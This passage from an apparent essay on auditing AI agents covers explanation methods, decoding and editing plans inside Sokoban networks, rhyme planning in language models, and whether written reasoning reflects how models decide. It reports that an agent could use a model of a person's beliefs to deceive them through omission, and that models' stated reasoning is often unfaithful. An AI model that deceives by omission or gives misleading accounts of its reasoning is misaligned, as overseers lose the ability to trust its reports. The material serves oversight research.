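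The method has a serious weakness for an auditor because it treats the agent's model as the truth. Suppose the agent still uses the faulty table and plans to load the cart before opening the door. The worker who has seen the door jam believes that it opens only while the cart is empty, so the plan looks impossible to them. Reconciliation would wrongly correct the worker by saying that the door doesn't need an empty cart. A worker who accepted this would discard the one fact that could prevent the failure. A safer system would show where the agent's model and the worker's beliefs disagree and ask someone to check which is right.

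To calculate the least it must reveal to make a plan look sensible, the agent also has to know what the person believes. The calculation assumes that the person can work out the best plan from those beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues report that studies have found the explanations useful in many settings, even though people don't reason this well. They also warn that an agent can use the same picture of a person's beliefs to deceive that person. The agent can use the same calculation to choose what to leave out.

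### An experiment with planted faults

None of these studies asked people to look for the same faults in a declarative plan and in an equivalent program. The view that people understand declarative plans better than code therefore still rests mainly on argument and example, as it did in the 1970s.

A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write a dozen workflows in both forms, then give each auditor half as plans and half as programs. A second group would get each workflow in the opposite form, so that differences between the workflows would cancel out. Most workflows would contain a planted fault, such as a payment that goes ahead after a refusal. The rest would be sound, because an auditor who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would record the faults found, the false alarms, the time taken and each auditor's confidence.

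The two versions must contain the same information. Comparing the four-step cart plan with `deliver` would be unfair, because only the function includes the six o'clock rule. A fair plan would state the rule too, perhaps as a condition for skipping a step. The test should also include some faults that no program can find from the file, such as a missing precondition that only a warehouse worker would notice.

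Auditors usually have tools, so the experiment should test them both with and without tools. In the condition with tools, readers of plans would get a validator and readers of programs a static analyser. If the plans helped only when auditors had the validator, the benefit would come from automatic checking, and firms would have little reason to expect a person to find faults just by reading the plan.

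## What if the plan exists only inside a trained network?

An auditor looking for a planted fault in a workflow can at least read the text. If the warehouse firm instead trains a neural network to drive the cart, the code that chooses each action might be as short as this.

```python
def next_action(x, layers):
    for weights, bias in layers:
        x = relu(weights @ x + bias)
    return ACTIONS[x.argmax()]
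```

The function takes a list of numbers that describe the warehouse, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and returns the action with the highest score. The same code would run a network that delivers every parcel and one that leaves parcels on the cart after six o'clock. The two networks would differ only in their weights, which no programmer wrote. An auditor who reads the code learns what arithmetic the program does, but not whether that arithmetic amounts to planning.

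Sometimes a plan exists only inside a trained network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To test whether a network does this, researchers first try to decode future steps from its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They then change those numbers and check whether the agent's later behaviour changes as they would expect from the decoded plan.

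### Decoding a plan from a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of how moves change the board and no search procedure. The network has three layers. Each holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

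The researchers guessed that these numbers would encode, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. They tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations:

1. Run the network on 3,000 levels and record the activations for each square at each move.
2. After each level, label the squares with what happened next: a box left upwards, downwards, to the left, to the right, or never.
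3. Train the probe to predict the label from a square's 32 numbers. It has one list of 32 weights for each of the five answers. It multiplies the numbers by each list, adds up the products and picks the answer with the largest total.
4. Test it on 1,000 new levels.
5. Train another probe on the board itself instead of the activations. If this one does equally well, the probe may be working out the answer without the network's help.

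A probe that always predicted "never" would be right for most squares, because no box ever leaves them. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For "up", it combines the share of "up" predictions that are correct with the share of actual "up" cases that the probe identifies. The table shows the range of scores across the four directions, for boxes and for the player's movements.

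| What the probe reads | Boxes | Player |
|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.72–0.80 |
| layer 2 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| layer 3 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.80–0.84 |
| the board | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |

When the decoded answers are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appears first and is then replaced by a detour. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded plan became more accurate as the network kept computing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that a similar network contained a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead.

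### Changing the plan

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although counting in twos requires no planning.

Bush and colleagues therefore intervened. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short route or a long one. The network normally chooses the short route in both. To the activations g of each square on the short route, they added w, the probe's own list of weights for "never":

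g′ = g + w.

They also added the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. This raises the probe's total for the chosen answer by w · w, which is always positive, so a change in the probe's reading is unsurprising. But the probe is not part of the network, so the network's moves will change in the same way only if it relies on the same information. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

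| Layer changed | Player's route | Same, random weights | Box's route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any large disturbance can keep the network from taking the short route. But they worked much less often than the targeted changes, especially in the third layer.

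Another, more convincing experiment used 200 further levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs to enter later. The network failed all of them unless it had extra time before its first move. Bush and colleagues then edited the plan so that the player would later step into the corridor. When they made this change in the second layer, the network usually solved the level without the extra time, by pushing the box out of the way. They had changed one step and the network had adjusted a different step to fit, which a stored list of moves would not do.

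### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights of another network of the same design. They call each of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, a channel. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the planned paths. The network builds the paths roughly like this:

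1. It marks a short piece of path next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also used their account to make the network work on larger boards. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

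This work also showed that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Changing the player's next action through a probe worked 21% of the time, compared with 53% through the channels themselves. For boxes, the figures were 83% and 86%. The account is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could find no clear meaning for 21 channels. They studied one network in detail and found the same main structures in four others.

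### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could instead improvise until the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

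The researchers had trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write towards "habit" instead, which changed the words in the middle of the line. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute misses some of its plans.

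Later studies disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single token. Before this change, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

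But they made the change at whichever position worked best for each model, which could be the last word of the first line instead of the line break. A change there may only alter the sound that the model retrieves later. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models do retrieve the rhyme this way, from the end of the first line when they near the end of the second. They count this as full planning only if the target word also influences the words before it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this happened over very short distances. For example, a feature for "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". They found little sign of it across a whole line of verse.

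*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly why decoding a plan isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. Probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in many models, and did so better in the larger ones. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 67% of lines switched to the new rhyme. In the 13 other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, at most 7% did.

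In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to steer four small models by injecting a word at the line break. In one model, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match it. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the method of finding features was different.

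Some language models choose a word well before they write it, but this seems to depend on the model and the task. All the models in these studies are weak by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, so current models may well plan more, but Ma and Rui's results for a 70-billion-parameter model are a reason not to assume so.

### Good actions that the agent doesn't take

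The gap between what a network represents and what it uses also affects agents. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as agents in a maze-like grid and a simulated web shop. They used a probe on the activations to find which available action the model represented as better. In 34% to 58% of the grid decisions, the probe identified the better action but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of decisions. In the shop, the probe was right but the agent chose a worse action in 40% to 44% of decisions.

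An auditor who relied on the probe alone would therefore often expect a better choice than the agent made. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues had more success with changes modelled on how the activations naturally vary when one action becomes better than another. These changes raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

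### A recovered plan beside a declared one

An agent might not follow a declared plan, but a plan recovered from its trained network comes from the mechanism that chooses its actions, and an intervention can confirm this. That is a great advantage, though recovered plans are worse than declared plans in most other respects.

A probe covers only what the researchers thought to look for. Suppose the firm's network has learned not to open the door after six. A probe for "the door will open" would give a negative result in the evening, but the result wouldn't show that the time was the reason. Somebody would have to suspect that the time mattered and test for it, as with the Python function `deliver`. And if all the recorded runs took place during the day, the probe might not work in the evening.

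A recovered plan also applies to only one set of weights. Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for each training stage they examined, and a firm would have to recheck its probes after each update. A linear probe takes little computation to train once someone has collected the data, but Maar and colleagues note that training a substitute like Anthropic's takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

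If the task's rules are known, as in Sokoban, a program could validate the decoded arrows like any other plan. The result would apply only to the plan decoded at that moment, because the network may change the plan before its next move.

### Can written reasoning take its place?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor something to read with almost no extra work. But this text may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

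In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be wrong too. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing noughts and crosses wrote that the board had two noughts and one empty square. The board actually had one nought and six empty squares, but the model still chose the best available move.

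A common test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint acknowledges it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), one study found that reasoning models acknowledged using the hint less than 20% of the time. Maar and colleagues point out that a model is planning ahead when it writes a justification for an answer it has already chosen. It writes the reasoning to lead to that answer, just as the line in the poem was written to lead to "rabbit".

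Some evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An auditor can therefore put more trust in the written steps of a long calculation than in the reasons an agent gives for an easy choice. But written reasoning can't replace a recovered plan unless tests have shown that the agent's actions depend on it.

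*Position* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require access to the network. The auditor changes the factor given as decisive in the agent's reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the warehouse agent writes that it is leaving the door shut because it is after six. The auditor can set the simulated clock to noon and run the agent again. If the door stays shut, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If the door opens, the time matters, but the agent may also be responding to something it didn't mention, such as the weight of the parcel.
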